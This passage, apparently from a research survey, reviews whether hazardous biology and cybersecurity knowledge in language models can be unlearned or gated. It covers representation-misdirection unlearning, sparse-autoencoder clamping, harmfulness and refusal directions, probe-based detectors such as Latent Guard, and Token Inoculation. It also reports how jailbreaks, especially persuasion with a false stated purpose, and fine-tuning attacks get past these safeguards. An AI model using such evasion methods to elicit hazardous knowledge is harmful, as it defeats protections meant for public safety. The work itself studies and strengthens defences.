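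It is also unclear whether the edit removes the knowledge or only makes it hard to reach. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the right answers from the edited models' internal states, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also tried an automated attack on one question from each subject. It made the original Yi model answer within 50 steps but got only gibberish from the edited version after 2,500. Neither result shows that the facts are gone from the weights. If the disrupted states prevent later layers from retrieving a fact, a probe on those states won't find it either. Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers. In a test with the first release, further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score, but that text contains the hazardous material, so the model may have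 learned it again.

### Why a generic retain set worked better

The model may have lost virology because nothing in the retain set required it to keep that knowledge. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets for each subject, but they trained on Wikitext instead, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the hazardous text, because similar text led the model to relearn what it was supposed to lose.

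When nearly identical sentences appear in both sets, the two losses work against each other, and with α at 1,200 the retain loss will usually outweigh the other. Wikitext avoids this conflict because it contains little advanced virology, but that also means destroying the model's knowledge of virology barely raises the retain loss.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, compared RMU with their own variant, SRMU, on Zephyr-7B, using a retain set that does come from the same subject. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

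| Method and retain set | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| RMU, Wikitext | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| RMU, same subject | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| SRMU, Wikitext | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| SRMU, same subject | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

When the retain set came from the same subject as the hazardous material, RMU removed much less hazardous knowledge and damaged general knowledge more, even after extensive tuning. This is good evidence that hazardous and benign knowledge are entangled, at least for RMU, because training the model to keep ordinary biology also preserved much of the hazardous biology.

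These retain sets are also easier to separate from hazardous knowledge than real dual-use material is. Li and colleagues built the biology set from general papers, excluding any with keywords from the hazardous topics. The search terms for the cybersecurity set included databases, operating systems and web development, but none were about security. So neither set contains much of the knowledge that both attackers and defenders want. The login tutorials would conflict far more than a general biology paper and one on enhanced pathogens do.

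### Selecting the features to disrupt

Chen and colleagues blame RMU's failure on its lack of selectivity, since it disrupts every number in an internal state in the same way. SRMU first estimates which numbers matter most for the hazardous text. It averages the internal states over samples from each set and, in the version that worked best, gives each position in the vector an importance of

I = log(1 + v_f / (v_r + ε))

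where v_f is the average value at that position on hazardous text, v_r is the average on retained text and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one position averages 3 on hazardous text and 1 on retained text, a second averages 1 on both, and a third averages 1 and 3. Their importances are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29. SRMU divides these by the largest, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.21, and multiplies each by a random sign and a constant to get the target for hazardous states. The retain loss is the same as RMU's.

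Without the importance weights, the model forgot slightly more of WMDP, but its MMLU score fell to 51.7 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for the full method. Replacing the random signs with random values between 0 and 1 made little difference. When Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero, the model forgot almost nothing, which fits the earlier finding that RMU works by making states too large to process. They ran all these comparisons with Wikitext as the retain set, so the weights may not have the same effect when the retain and forget sets overlap.

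With same-subject text, SRMU reduced the biology score by 26 points, compared with 16 for RMU, with a similar drop in MMLU. Part of RMU's failure was therefore due to the method, not the knowledge. SRMU's advantage in cybersecurity was much smaller. Another variant of RMU, which adjusts the size of the target during training, had already reached 37.7 per cent in that subject, only 0.6 points behind SRMU. Even in biology, the model still scored well above chance after SRMU, and its MMLU score fell by 6 points. Chen and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score, so their results do not show whether the model retained introductory virology.

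A single position in an internal state often contributes to many concepts, which limits how selective SRMU can be. Sparse autoencoders are meant to overcome this limit. They are small networks that convert each internal state into a much longer list of features, most of them close to zero, and then reconstruct the state from that list. Individual features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. If one feature represented only bioweapons, a developer could suppress it and leave the rest alone.

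Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried this on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They counted how often each of about 16,000 features was active on WMDP's hazardous biology papers and on its harmless ones. They discarded features active on more than a small fraction of tokens in the harmless papers and, from the rest, kept those most often active in the hazardous ones. In an earlier version of this approach, other researchers set each selected feature to a negative value whenever it was above zero. Features are rarely exactly zero, so this happened too often, and Khoriaty and colleagues raised the threshold.

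Their best version, Refusal Clamp, uses ten such features only as a trigger. If any of them exceeds the threshold, the method sets a different feature, associated with refusal, to −500. It isn't obvious why a large negative value on a refusal feature should help, and the edit may just make the state unusable, much as RMU does. Refusal Clamp lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 58.6 to 27.2 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for RMU on the same model. On a selection of MMLU subjects, it lowered accuracy from 57.1 to 53.5 per cent, while RMU raised it slightly to 58.3 per cent.

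Khoriaty and colleagues combined the two results by multiplying the share of above-chance accuracy the model kept on MMLU by the share it lost on WMDP. Refusal Clamp scored 0.82 and RMU 0.81, which is too close to say that either is better. The MMLU questions are also a weak test of precision because they covered only high-school history, high-school geography, human ageing and college computer science. An edit could remove all of the model's knowledge of virology without affecting the MMLU score.

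Khoriaty and colleagues point out another problem with the comparison. They chose their features by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology, but trained RMU with Wikitext as its retain set, which may have favoured their method on subjects close to biology. The features were active much more often on one kind of biology paper than on the other, so the model seems to represent some difference between them. That difference is enough to trigger an intervention, but it does not separate hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge. Clamping the features leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who has the weights can remove the clamp.

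### Editing only what benign questions do not use

SRMU and clamping both look for what distinguishes hazardous text. Ronchetti's orthogonal boundary unlearning instead finds the directions the model uses to answer benign questions in a dual-use subject, and prevents any change that acts along them.

The method passes benign questions through the model and records the vectors h that enter a chosen layer. It averages the matrices hhᵀ over all tokens and takes the eigenvectors of the result, which are the directions in which the benign states are largest. It then keeps as many of these as it needs to account for a chosen share of the total, usually 95 per cent. If V is the matrix with these directions as its columns, then

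P = I − VVᵀ

removes the protected part of any vector and leaves the rest. An edit ΔW to the layer's weights becomes ΔW·P, so it has no effect on a vector that lies entirely within the protected directions.

For example, if all benign states in a two-dimensional space lie along the first axis, multiplying by P sets the first coordinate of any state to zero. The benign state (3, 0) becomes (0, 0), so the edit can't affect it. The hazardous state (2, 5) becomes (0, 5), so the edit acts only on the second coordinate. A hazardous state at (4, 0) would also become (0, 0), and the edit couldn't affect it either. The method therefore can't remove knowledge that hazardous states share with benign ones, and tries to remove only the rest.

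The benign questions seem to leave most dimensions free. In the last quarter of the layers, 95 per cent of the benign total took up 8 per cent of the available dimensions on average. However, this figure comes from 100 benign questions, and the protected space grows as more are added. In a separate measurement at middle and later layers, it grew from 4 per cent of the dimensions with 10 questions to 26.6 per cent with 500. Legitimate uses of a subject like cybersecurity are far more varied than 500 questions could cover. The hazardous knowledge also may not lie in the free dimensions.

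Ronchetti took benign questions from the ConceptGuard pairs of Kale and Harris, and kept 519 pairs for testing. He trained small adapters to make hazardous cybersecurity text less probable, allowing changes only in the unprotected directions. The table shows four recent open models before and after this training. The last column gives contextual separation, scored here only by whether the model complied. The other two columns give the percentage of correct answers.

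| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 0.77 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 0.69 → 0.77 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 0.22 → 0.33 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 0.01 → 0.00 |

After the edit, Qwen separated harmful from benign questions well. It complied with 3.9 per cent of the harmful ones, down from 22.5 per cent, and still complied with all of the benign ones. However, it kept nearly all of its hazardous knowledge, as its score on the hazardous questions fell by only about a point. Granite lost hazardous knowledge, but also most of its general knowledge. It still complied with 99.8 per cent of the benign questions because this measure records only whether the model answers, not whether the answer is good.

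A second version of the method, which needs no training, shows the trade-off more directly. It takes the main directions of hazardous text, removes the protected part from them, and subtracts the rest from the weights. On Gemma, scores for hazardous knowledge (WMDP cybersecurity) and general knowledge (MMLU) both fell as less of the benign total was protected. With 99 per cent protected, the scores were 40.1 and 56.5 per cent respectively. They fell to 39.1 and 54.6 with 95 per cent protected, and to 35.0 and 49.6 with 90 per cent.

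Entanglement would predict this pattern, but there are other explanations. Both tests are multiple-choice, so an edit that made the model worse at that format would lower both scores. Ronchetti may also have left the facts in place by editing the wrong part of the model. He edited the attention outputs of late layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Li and colleagues edited a different part of earlier layers because they believed that facts are stored there. Nobody has yet tested Ronchetti's method on a large model, and he did not compare it with RMU.

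His other tests are hard to interpret. After further training on hazardous text, an edit without the protection lost half its effect within 30 steps, while the protected edits showed no such loss in 100. But the protected edit had lowered Qwen's WMDP score by only 1.2 points, or about 24 questions out of 1,987, so there was very little to recover. In another test, when a benign exchange on the same concept came before the harmful request, the protected model's compliance rose from 1.5 to 15.8 per cent, while the unprotected model's fell from 4.2 per cent to zero. Ronchetti suggests that the unprotected edit had damaged the model's ability to use the benign exchange at all. If so, preserving the benign knowledge also left it possible for context to elicit a harmful answer.

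Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly makes models refuse more often and does little to erase facts. He trained on raw technical text with no examples of refusals, but in models that already refused some harmful questions, making hazardous continuations less likely seems to have left refusal as the most probable alternative. SmolLM3 complied with 98.8 per cent of the harmful questions before the edit, so there was almost no existing tendency to refuse for the edit to strengthen, and the model's separation stayed near zero.

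## The view that the separable part is the model's judgement of harm

Ronchetti's edits left most of the hazardous knowledge in place but made some models refuse harmful questions more often. Some researchers would leave the knowledge untouched and use the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, either reading it to decide what to block or strengthening its effect on the answer. Legitimate users would then keep access to everything the model knows.

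For this to work, the signal has to be distinct from the decision to refuse. Otherwise a jailbreak that suppresses refusal would suppress the signal too. The signal also has to depend on the request's purpose, because a signal that responded only to alarming subjects would block the login tutorial for developers along with the one for attackers. There is good evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, but much weaker evidence that the signal depends on purpose.

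### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

The software around a chat model adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to close the user's turn and open the model's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compares the internal states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the added tokens. The model has processed the whole request by both points, so both states can reflect all of it.

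Removing the added tokens lowered the refusal rate on a set of plainly harmful requests from 100 to 85.3 per cent for Llama-2-7B, from 96 to 58.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B, and from 98 to 81.3 per cent for Qwen2-7B. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspected that a model detects harm by the end of the instruction, but forms much of its refusal only while processing the tokens that follow.

This is hard to test on ordinary examples, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues averaged the states for harmful requests that the model had refused, did the same for harmless requests that it had answered, and scored any other state h by which average it was closer to:

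s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

If a state has a cosine of 0.7 with the first average and 0.5 with the second, its score is 0.2, which places it with the refused harmful requests. The scores are most informative when the model makes a mistake. A harmful request that the model answered should score above zero if the states reflect harm, and below zero if they reflect refusal. The opposite holds for a harmless request that the model refused.

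At the last token of the instruction, the average scores matched whether a request was harmful. Harmful requests that the models had answered scored with the harmful group, and harmless ones that they had refused scored with the harmless group. At the last of the added tokens, the scores instead matched whether the models had refused. Zhao and colleagues checked several neighbouring tokens, but the scores grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

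### The reply inversion task

Scores like these show what someone could read from the states, but not what the model uses. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned the averages into two directions for steering:

v_harm = μ_harmful − μ_harmless, at the last token of the instruction

v_refuse = μ_refused − μ_answered, at the last added token

In Llama-2 the harmfulness and refusal directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1. Even so, adding either one to the states of harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama-3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

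Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals doesn't show whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite replies. After the user's request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering should move the reply towards "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the request as more harmful, but leave the reply at "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

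For a harmless request, such as how to turn off the lights in a room, the unsteered model should answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left most of them unchanged. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is the strongest evidence that the two are distinct, because it shows that each direction affects the model's answers differently. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also worded the question differently for different models, since small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. These differences could affect the size of the results,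 but it is hard to see how they would produce opposite ones. All three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues describe the work as an existence proof that may not carry over to larger models.

### How the direction varies with the kind of harm

If a single judgement of harm covered every subject, the harmfulness direction should be similar for weapons, fraud and hate speech. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category in a collection of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 (an angle of about 53 degrees) with those for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average cosine of 0.89 (about 27 degrees) with the others.

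They then tested whether each category's direction could make the model label requests about hate, harassment and violence as harmless. The directions from that category and from adult content succeeded every time. The direction from political campaigning succeeded only 32 per cent of the time, and the average across all categories was 52 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that models have a fine-grained understanding of different risks. But each direction comes from subtracting harmless requests from harmful ones on a particular subject. If the harmless requests are about other subjects, the direction will contain the subject as well as the harm. A direction for chemical weapons would then partly be a direction for chemistry, and a chemist's ordinary questions would score higher on it than a cook's. The variation between categories is at least as easy to explain by these differences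 in subject.

### What Latent Guard achieved

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the harmfulness score. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to compute the two averages. For each new request, it averages the score over all layers at the last token of the instruction and flags the request if the result is above zero. The model already computes the states used for the score, so the check adds almost no computation.

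The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model of 8 billion parameters that its developers trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. It gives the percentage of cases that each detector classified correctly, with Llama Guard 3 first and Latent Guard second. All the cases were ones in which the model under study had gone wrong.

| Test cases | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
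|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with optimised suffixes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 0.0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Jailbreaks with templates | 76.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Plain harmful requests the model answered | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 84.4 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |

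Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one, which is impressive for a method that consists of two averages and a subtraction. Yet with Llama-3 and Qwen2 it missed more than 40 per cent of the plain harmful requests that the model had answered. Such requests scored as harmful on average, but a large minority did not. In those cases the model had apparently failed to judge the request harmful as well as failing to refuse it.

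The results on harmless requests also need some caution, because the requests came from XSTest and the pool of harmless examples behind the averages included other XSTest prompts. Latent Guard did considerably worse on less familiar material. In ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Llama-3 version flagged 31.7 per cent of unsafe messages and the Qwen2 version 34 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for Llama Guard. The Llama-2 version, which had done best in the first test, flagged 72.7 per cent of unsafe messages but classified only 35.3 per cent of safe messages as safe.

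On a moderation set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5 per cent of sexual content, while Llama Guard caught 92.4 per cent. Adding a few examples from the same set, such as 50 sexual ones, raised the Qwen2 version's rate to 94.1 per cent. The states seem to have contained the information already, but the original averages seem to have pointed in the wrong direction for it.

Persuasion sometimes brought the harmfulness score itself below zero, whereas the other jailbreaks mostly suppressed the refusal signal and often left the harmfulness score high. Persuasion rewords a request, often so that it appears to serve a respectable purpose. A dual-use safeguard needs a signal that responds to the stated purpose but, as with rerouting, an attacker can supply a false one.

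### Whether probes detect harm or wording

Many studies have reported that simple probes recognise harmful requests almost perfectly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reproduced this with seven open models. They trained each probe on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, such as Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The probes were about 99 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets.

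Accuracy fell sharply on harmful prompts from other sets. Probes trained on one harmful set recognised between 10.5 and 43.4 per cent of the prompts in two others, depending on the model and the test. Probes trained on a set called ForbiddenQuestions recognised between 0 and 15.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so these probes must have learned something that made them label most harmful prompts harmless. They probably learned to tell questions from commands, because their harmful examples were questions, while Alpaca and the new harmful prompts are mostly commands.

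Wang and colleagues tested the role of phrasing by replacing the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless sentences. When the researchers paraphrased some of them so that they no longer sounded like the originals, the probes correctly classified at least 82.7 per cent as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original sets.

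These results show that near-perfect probe scores on mismatched examples are very weak evidence that a probe has detected harm, but not that the model lacks a judgement of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the same models whether each prompt was harmful, accuracy was at least 96.5 per cent, including on the sets where the probes had failed. The models could therefore identify the harmful prompts, even though the probes had learned something else. However, these prompts were either plainly harmful or ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart, and the researchers did not report the models' answers for the bread-making sentences or XSTest.

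Part of the trouble is that an internal state has thousands of numbers and a probe usually has only a few hundred examples, so some line will separate almost any two groups. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found that probes for politically sensitive topics could reach 100 per cent accuracy, but so could probes trained on the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels. When he kept a whole category of topics out of training and tested on it, the probes trained on the correct labels still scored between 91 and 100 per cent, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

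It helps to train probes on data where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest for this and tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training. The probes' AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was between 0.878 and 0.931 on four models, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text.

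He trained these probes on base models, which have not had chat training, so the difference they detected is unlikely to come from training to refuse. The difference also remained after later training. The direction separating the two kinds of prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees in models derived from the base models, but the original probes worked almost as well on them, with changes in AUC between −0.011 and +0.027.

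On OR-Bench, the same probes' AUC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of toxic prompts, at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, and 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen to catch 90 per cent of harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. These figures depend on OR-Bench's labels, which come from automated moderation, but they suggest that some of what the probes had learned about harm was specific to XSTest.

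Other recent results are somewhat more favourable. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how the evidence of harm changes from layer to layer. When the detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, fell by only 4 to 8 points. The paper also reports that the detector correctly let through most of XSTest's harmless prompts, because these do not produce the steady rise in evidence that harmful prompts do. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 99 per cent on one benchmark but 83 and 84 per cent on two others, so results still depend a good deal on the benchmark. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of several turns. This fits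 Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that a preceding conversation can make a harmful answer look harmless to a probe.

Even a probe that generalized perfectly across these datasets might not help with dual-use knowledge. XSTest pairs a question about killing a Python process with a harmful one about killing a person, so a probe can succeed by detecting the difference in topic, as with the toxin and the cleaning chemicals. Frank found that the same keyword produced different scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt framed it, which hints at a signal beyond topic. Testing for that signal directly requires pairs that keep the concept and change its use, such as those of Kale and Harris.

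### How a judgement becomes a refusal

A model may judge a request correctly and still give a harmful answer, because the judgement affects behaviour only through later computation, which can fail.

Chinese political censorship is one example. Frank reports that probes identified politically sensitive questions in four models with at least 93.8 per cent accuracy, even on categories left out of the probes' training. But the models responded to these questions quite differently. In a sample of Chinese-language answers, Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda 94 per cent of the time, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers 88 per cent of the time. Recognising a sensitive topic did not determine how a model responded, and the difference presumably comes from how the models were trained.

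Frank looked for the components that connect recognition to refusal. He studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. He narrowed Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads to ten and swapped each head's output between a sensitive prompt and a matched ordinary one, measuring how much this changed the probability of an ordinary answer. The best candidate for a trigger was a head in layer 17, just after the signal of a sensitive topic forms in layers 15 and 16. Disabling it weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads he tested, which normally amplify the push towards refusal.

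This trigger had very little effect. Replacing its output with the output from the ordinary prompt closed 1.1 per cent of the gap between the two prompts, and the reverse swap produced 0.3 per cent of the gap. Frank found similar arrangements in two other models, but disabling one head barely changed what they wrote. Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful requests in one comparison and still refused 32 without its trigger head. Disabling ten heads spread over several layers reduced this to 8. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling a larger group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. The link between judgement and refusal seems to run through many components, which would leave developers no single connection to reinforce.

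The link can also be weaker in some languages than in others. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that passes each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. They translated 100 pairs of malicious and matched benign prompts into six languages and computed a harm direction for each language. In a middle layer, the cosine between these directions was about 0.95 for pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 for English paired with an Indian language. This is better evidence for a shared signal than most studies offer, because the benign prompts were matched to the malicious ones.

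The direction separating refused requests from answered ones was almost at right angles to the harm direction in the same layer, with cosines from 0.04 to 0.15. Many of the experts most associated with harmful prompts were the same for English and the Indian languages in the middle of the network, but hardly any were by the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that uneven refusal across languages is not a failure to detect harm. This may be slightly too strong, since the harm signal was larger in English and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

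They also tried strengthening the signal by adding the harm direction. Doing this in a single pass through the model had no lasting effect on the output, but doing it at every step of writing made the model refuse 65 per cent of the malicious prompts it had previously answered and only 4 per cent of the benign ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13 per cent of the time. The view predicts few refusals of benign prompts, because strengthening the judgement should have little effect where there is no harm to judge. But the researchers did not measure how this steering affects the fluency of the model's text, and the answers it still gives may be worse.

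Li and Harris found the same gap between judgement and behaviour in a model that skips layers. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946, but of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as harmful at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer ran, which seldom affected whether the model refused. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running one turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one case, while another 170 refusals stayed the same.

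### A harmful state in a harmless request

One experiment by Li and Harris closely resembles the case of the login tutorials. They asked the model for a tutorial teaching developers to find and repair authentication flaws. At layer 16, they replaced the internal state of the last input token with the state from a request for a tutorial teaching attackers to exploit such flaws. They changed nothing else and let the model answer.

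Without the replacement, the model began the tutorial. With it, the model opened with a disclaimer that it could not provide tutorials, then gave a general outline of how developers can find and repair the flaws. Putting the request's own state back in the same place did not change the answer, and a random state of the same size did not produce the disclaimer. Li and Harris infer that the model's tendency to refuse can change while its understanding of the task stays the same.

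The result fits the view that the judgement is separable from the knowledge, but it comes from only one pair of prompts. The experiment also replaced the state of only one token, and later layers could still get the task from the other tokens, whose states described a tutorial for developers. The task would therefore probably have survived even if the transferred state had mixed judgement with knowledge. That state came from the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that states follow refusal more than harm, so the transfer may have moved a tendency to decline rather than a judgement about attackers. The model replaced the tutorial with an offer of an outline even though the developer's request was still harmless.

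## The view that the separation has to be trained in

Rerouting, unlearning and probes mostly depend on differences that ordinary training happened to leave in a model's internal states. That training creates little pressure to separate hazardous virology from the rest of the field, so some researchers conclude that a clean boundary will exist only if developers create one. Developers can train the model to treat hazardous knowledge differently, or control which of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) store that knowledge.

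### Token Inoculation

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) is the most direct attempt to teach the difference. Its method, Token Inoculation, keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model but makes the use of that knowledge depend on a special token, called the mark below, which only the provider can insert. Lee, Han and Yun adapted the method from inoculation prompting, in which developers use an explicit instruction to elicit a bad behaviour during training. The model ties the behaviour to the instruction and tends not to show it otherwise.

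Lee and colleagues first had to decide which sentences were hazardous, so they wrote two lists of keywords. The "manipulation" list has 20 patterns, mostly laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", with a few such as "bioweapon". The "clinical" list has 13, including "patient", "outbreak" and "questionnaire". They took 1,000 sentences matching each list from WMDP's hazardous biology papers, converted each sentence to a vector with a small separate model, and subtracted the clinical average from the manipulation average, much as Schwarz did with internal states. A sentence's hazard score is the cosine between its vector and this difference. They put the mark directly in front of every sentence that scored above 0.15, which was 40.5 per cent of the total.

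The researchers then continued pretraining a chat model, training it to predict ordinary text, on 5,000 of these papers and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. This taught the model to associate the mark with hazardous biology. They did not score its predictions of the mark itself, so the model never learned to write the mark.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions only when the mark was present. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions generated from the hazardous papers, with the mark placed just before each correct answer. They also paired 500 of the same questions with refusals and no mark, and added about 7,000 ordinary conversations and general questions. In normal use the provider leaves the mark out, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

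Lee and colleagues teach the model the answers it is supposed to withhold. They reason that a model trained only to refuse can succeed by refusing anything that looks like virology. To predict the hazardous answer as well, the model has to represent what the question is asking for, and they think it then bases its refusal on that representation. A similar but benign question calls for a different answer, so the model should be less likely to refuse it.

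### Results on Qwen2.5-14B

The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly, averaged over three training runs. The MMLU figure is a weighted average over only the biology, virology and non-science subjects. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so scores can fall below chance.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | – |
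| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 0.831 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 0.421 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.688 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of the original WMDP score that the method removed and the share of the original MMLU virology score that it kept. Token Inoculation removed 77 per cent of the WMDP score and kept 90 per cent of the virology score, which fell from 53.6 to 48.2 per cent. RMU's combined score implies that it kept roughly two-thirds of the virology score. As in Li and colleagues' own tests, the MMLU average does not show this loss.

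Plain refusal training used the same refusals and ordinary examples, but no marks and no hazardous answers. It suppressed hazardous answers most but badly damaged everything else. The size of the gap is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.353 on a score of 0.421). It scored 0.642 in a separate comparison in the same paper.

Token Inoculation also had the highest combined score on the four other models tested, though some of those results were much weaker. On Llama-3.1-8B, the WMDP biology score was still 30.2 per cent, and the MMLU average fell from 71.9 to 56.2. On the smallest Qwen model, RMU preserved more general knowledge than Token Inoculation did. Both the marking of the text and the fine-tuning mattered. On Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning without the earlier marking left the WMDP score at 36.9 per cent.

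In a test of how a provider might serve the model, Qwen2.5-14B refused 86.3 per cent of hazardous questions without the mark. When the provider's software inserted the mark at the start of the answer, the model refused none and got 80.4 per cent right, slightly more than the original model, so the knowledge was still there. A provider could therefore serve both the public and approved researchers from one set of weights, whereas Li and colleagues' proposal requires a separate unrestricted model.

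### Questions without answer options

Multiple-choice tests show little about what a model would write for a user, so Lee and colleagues also removed the answer options and had a language model grade the replies. The Token Inoculation model refused 87.9 per cent of the hazardous questions and answered 5.3 per cent correctly, while the RMU model refused almost none and answered 91.2 per cent wrongly.

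A wrong answer can still be dangerous if it contains usable laboratory detail. Three language models checked each reply for such detail, and 13.8 per cent of RMU's replies were flagged by at least one of them, compared with 6.9 per cent for Token Inoculation and 45 per cent for the original model. On 142 questions whose correct answers themselves contained usable detail, the figures were 38.7 per cent for RMU, 8.5 per cent for Token Inoculation and 88.7 per cent for the original model. Plain refusal training did better than either method, with 3.5 per cent of replies flagged overall. The comparison somewhat favours the refusal methods, because Lee and colleagues retrained those for open-ended answers but reused the existing RMU model. Each method also had only one run.

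The model trained with Token Inoculation still refused 30.1 per cent of benign virology questions, compared with 48.2 per cent for plain refusal training and none for the original model. The share of correct answers fell only from 34.3 to 29.5 per cent, probably because the original model would have got most of the refused questions wrong anyway. Refusing nearly a third of the questions could reduce accuracy more in a model with greater knowledge of virology.

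### The overlap between hazardous and benign questions

To see where these refusals fall, Lee and colleagues took the internal state just before each answer at layer 45 of 48. They reduced each state from 5,120 numbers to the two dimensions along which the states varied most. The main dimension ran almost exactly from the average virology question to the average hazardous one. But 43 per cent of the benign virology questions lay inside the region that held 90 per cent of the hazardous ones.

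Plain refusal training put the boundary between answering and refusing through the middle of this overlap, and the model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. With Token Inoculation, the boundary moved to the edge of the hazardous group, and the model refused 33 of them. Among questions at the same position on the main dimension, its refusal rate was as high as 100% for hazardous questions but at most about a third for benign ones.

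The model must therefore have used a difference that the main dimension does not show. Groups that are separate in the full 5,120-dimensional space can appear to overlap in two dimensions, so the 43 per cent figure is weak evidence that the knowledge itself is entangled. The difference may not be hazard, because the hazardous questions came from WMDP and the benign ones from MMLU, and the two tests also differ in difficulty and style. A model that had learned to recognise WMDP's style would produce a similar pattern.

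### Whether refusal improves with knowledge

Lee and colleagues then tested their explanation with an experiment. Starting from one marked model, they varied the share of hazardous fine-tuning questions that came with a correct answer, from 30 to 100 per cent in five steps, with five runs at each step. Everything else stayed the same. They measured how selective the refusals were:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

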